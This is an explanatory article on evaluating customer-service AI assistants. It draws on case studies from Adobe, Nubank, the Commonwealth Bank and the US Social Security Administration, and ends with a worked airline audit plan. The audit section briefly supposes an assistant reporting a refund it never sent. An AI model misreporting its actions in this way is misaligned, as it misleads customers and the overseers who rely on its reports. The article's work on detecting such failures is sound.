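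Some customers probably came back about something else, so the 39.8% repeat-contact rate isn't a failure rate. But the closure and repeat-contact rates add up to 120.6%, so if they describe the same conversations, at least a fifth of those conversations closed without a human and still led to another contact. Stoianov and colleagues track repeat contact because, they note, closure doesn't necessarily mean resolution.

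### How Adobe grades errors

A resolution rate treats every closed conversation alike. Adobe instead grades its assistant's wrong answers by whether the user can tell they are wrong. The assistant answers marketers' questions about how the Adobe Experience Platform works and about the customer's own data. *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels. The examples in the table are invented.

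| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | Looks right but is wrong | A plausible but false count of customers in an audience |
| Severity 1 | Looks wrong, and the user can't recover | An error message however the user words the question |
| Severity 2 | Looks wrong, but the user can recover | A count for the wrong audience, corrected after rewording |

Adobe's engineers focus on Severity 0 errors and aim to keep them below 5%. Most of these errors would be invisible failures, which a resolution rate counts as successes.

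An expert would catch errors in an answer that a new user would miss, so Adobe has its annotators answer a series of narrow questions instead of choosing a severity level themselves. A decision tree then turns their answers into a level. Experts settle disagreements, which lets Adobe use less specialised annotators for most of the work.

**Sampling.** Adobe's annotators could no longer label every answer once the assistant was publicly available. The simplest alternative is a random sample, but Adobe got better results from a *coreset*, a small weighted selection that resembles the full set. A language model turns each question q and answer a into a list of numbers, φ(q, a), that represents their meaning. An algorithm then chooses k conversations and gives each a weight w, so as to minimise

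‖Σ wᵢφ(qᵢ, aᵢ) − Σ φ(qᵢ, aᵢ)‖²

The first sum covers the chosen conversations and the second covers all of them. If severity depends roughly linearly on φ, a selection with nearly the same total should have nearly the same share of errors at each level.

When Adobe tested this on conversations it had already labelled, a coreset of 100 was as accurate as a random sample of 125, and a coreset of 450 was as accurate as a random sample of 640. The coresets needed 20% to 30% fewer labels, which saves an expert about a day's work. However, the method assumes that wrong answers have different numbers from right ones. That is doubtful for Severity 0, where the only difference may be one false figure. A random sample doesn't need this assumption, and its margin of error is easy to calculate.

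Different teams build the parts of Adobe's assistant that interpret the question, find documents or query data, and write the answer. Every quarter, Adobe adds newly labelled conversations to a shared development set, which teams can use while they work, and a shared holdout set, which they can use only for a final check before launch. Replaying the holdout questions shows whether a better search component, for example, reduces errors in the whole assistant. Annotators can then focus on the answers that changed.

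Developers can also use the severity levels to find fixes that don't require changing the model. Showing how the assistant arrived at a count can help users notice when the count is wrong, and suggesting another way to phrase a question can help them recover. In earlier work, Adobe's researchers found that such changes could help as much as upgrading a model. Outsiders can copy the method, but they can't tell whether Adobe has met its 5% target because Maharaj and colleagues don't publish the assistant's error rates.

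Adobe published later results for a different assistant, which answered questions from people attending its annual conference. *Adobe Summit Concierge Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers examined 624 interactions from internal testing before and during the event and found 188 (30%) that needed a fix. These included 79 errors in general information about the event or Adobe's products, 30 in answers from structured data, and 20 in working out what kind of question the user had asked. Employees wrote the questions and used thumbs-down ratings to guide the review, so the 30% is not a failure rate for attendees. After Adobe improved the instructions for rewriting ambiguous questions, the share of questions sent to the right component rose from 89.1% to 96.1%.

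### When simple operational metrics are enough

Companies have good reasons to use simple figures such as resolution and handoff rates. These take almost no extra work to collect, because the software already records when a conversation closes and whether a human joined. They also cover every conversation, and a company can compare them over time for the same product.

Comparing the resolution rates of two versions of an assistant is fair if the definition of a resolution, the mix of requests and the way customers reach a human stay the same, which is easiest to ensure in a randomised test. If the rate falls from 70% to 60% for customers who got an update, the company should investigate, even if it doesn't know the true success rate of either version.

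The bank Nubank has evidence that simple metrics can track quality. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of its assistant for customers waiting for a bank card. Versions with fewer errors in offline tests generally had higher satisfaction scores and higher self-service rates, meaning more customers finished without a human. The self-service rate eventually rose 29 percentage points above the first version's. The study covers only a few versions of one assistant, but companies use these metrics for this kind of comparison.

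A metric becomes less informative when a company tries to improve it directly. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise satisfaction by sending difficult or frustrated customers straight to staff, which lowers the self-service rate. Conversely, an airline that hid the button for reaching a person would probably raise its resolution rate, at least until customers began to phone.

Demand can also change. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* reports that staff told the union calls were rising and managers were offering overtime to cope. After the union took the dispute to Australia's Fair Work Commission, the bank conceded that workloads had increased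 and kept the jobs, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week, but staff would still have had more work if the number of new calls was higher than that.

### The Social Security phone line

Official figures can be accurate and still differ greatly from what callers experience. The US Social Security Administration uses a chatbot to answer common questions by phone. In July 2025 the agency said the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. When one caller, John McGing, asked how to prevent overpayments to his son, the bot kept giving stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and connected him to a person.

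After a senator complained about waiting times, the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General audited the agency's published telephone figures. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) concludes that the figures were accurate and that service had improved. In the year to September 2025, staff or automation served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. But about 25 million calls ended without service, because callers hung up, missed a callback, never received one or found every line busy.

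The Social Security Administration's published average phone wait for June 2025 was 13.3 minutes, but callers who stayed on the line to speak to an employee waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The agency counted anyone who accepted a callback at the start as having waited zero minutes, which would explain the gap if about four-fifths of callers accepted one. Over the whole year, the average wait for a callback ranged from one to two and a half hours, depending on the month.

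The agency knows much less about whether the bot solved callers' problems. In its survey after calls, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation couldn't take the survey. These callers must make up roughly half of the 68 million served, since employees answered or returned about 33 million calls.

### An audit that a deployer could run

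The table shows the steps an airline might take to measure how often its assistant fails.

| Step | Main cost | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Draw tasks at random, including abandoned ones | A few hours of data work | Relying on complaints or hand-picked cases |
| Define success for each type of task in advance | Meetings and a small trial | Choosing the definition that gives the best result |
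| Check bookings and payments | About 5 minutes per task | Believing the assistant when it reports a refund it never sent |
| Have two people read each conversation | About 20 minutes per task | Missing bad advice that left the records correct |
| Label more conversations with a model judge | Computing, plus human checks of the judge | Missing rare problems that a small sample doesn't contain |
| Look for repeat contact by chat, phone and email | A wait of a week or more, and linked customer records | Counting silence as success |
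| Report each task type and level of stakes separately | A larger sample of the rarer tasks | Hiding failed refunds behind thousands of easy questions |

These times are rough guesses, but at those rates, checking 600 tasks would take one person about 250 hours, or a little over six weeks of work. Most of that time would be spent reading, and some companies do more reading than this. At T-Tech, five trained assessors labelled each conversation without knowing which system had produced it, and an error counted only if at least three of them chose the same category.

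Separate rates require planning before the sample is drawn. Suppose 90% of the airline's tasks are simple questions and 10% are refunds. A random sample of 600 would contain only about 60 refunds. If the airline instead takes 300 of each and finds that 8% of the questions and 30% of the refunds failed, it weights them by their real shares:

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 30% = 10.2%

The larger refund sample cuts the margin of error for refunds from about ±12 percentage points to about ±5. The overall figure becomes slightly less precise, but that is an acceptable tradeoff if failed refunds cost customers hundreds of dollars.

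A model judge adds less precision than the number of conversations it labels suggests. Suppose an airline's judge labels 10,000 conversations and marks 13% as failures. People check a random 400 and find 64 failures (16%), while the judge marked only 48 of the 400 (12%). It missed 28 failures and wrongly flagged 12 successes. The airline adds the four-point shortfall to the judge's overall rate, for an estimate of 17%. The margin of error is about 3.1 points, compared with 3.6 from the 400 human reviews alone. The judge's 10,000 labels improve precision about as much as 125 extra human reviews would.

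In this example, the judge agrees with people 90% of the time. If it agreed only 80%, this correction would give a margin of about 4.4 points, and the airline would do better to ignore the judge. After tuning on expert labels, Nubank's judges agreed with the experts on 73% to 89% of test cases, depending on what they were checking.

A judge is more useful for deciding which answers people should review. For the conference assistant, Adobe's judge compared answers to 3,000 standard questions with facts from the event database and sent only 220 to reviewers. This worked because the right answers were known. An airline without a list of right answers should also give reviewers a random sample of the conversations its judge passed, because the judge would pass a conversation in which the assistant promised a refund that was never paid.
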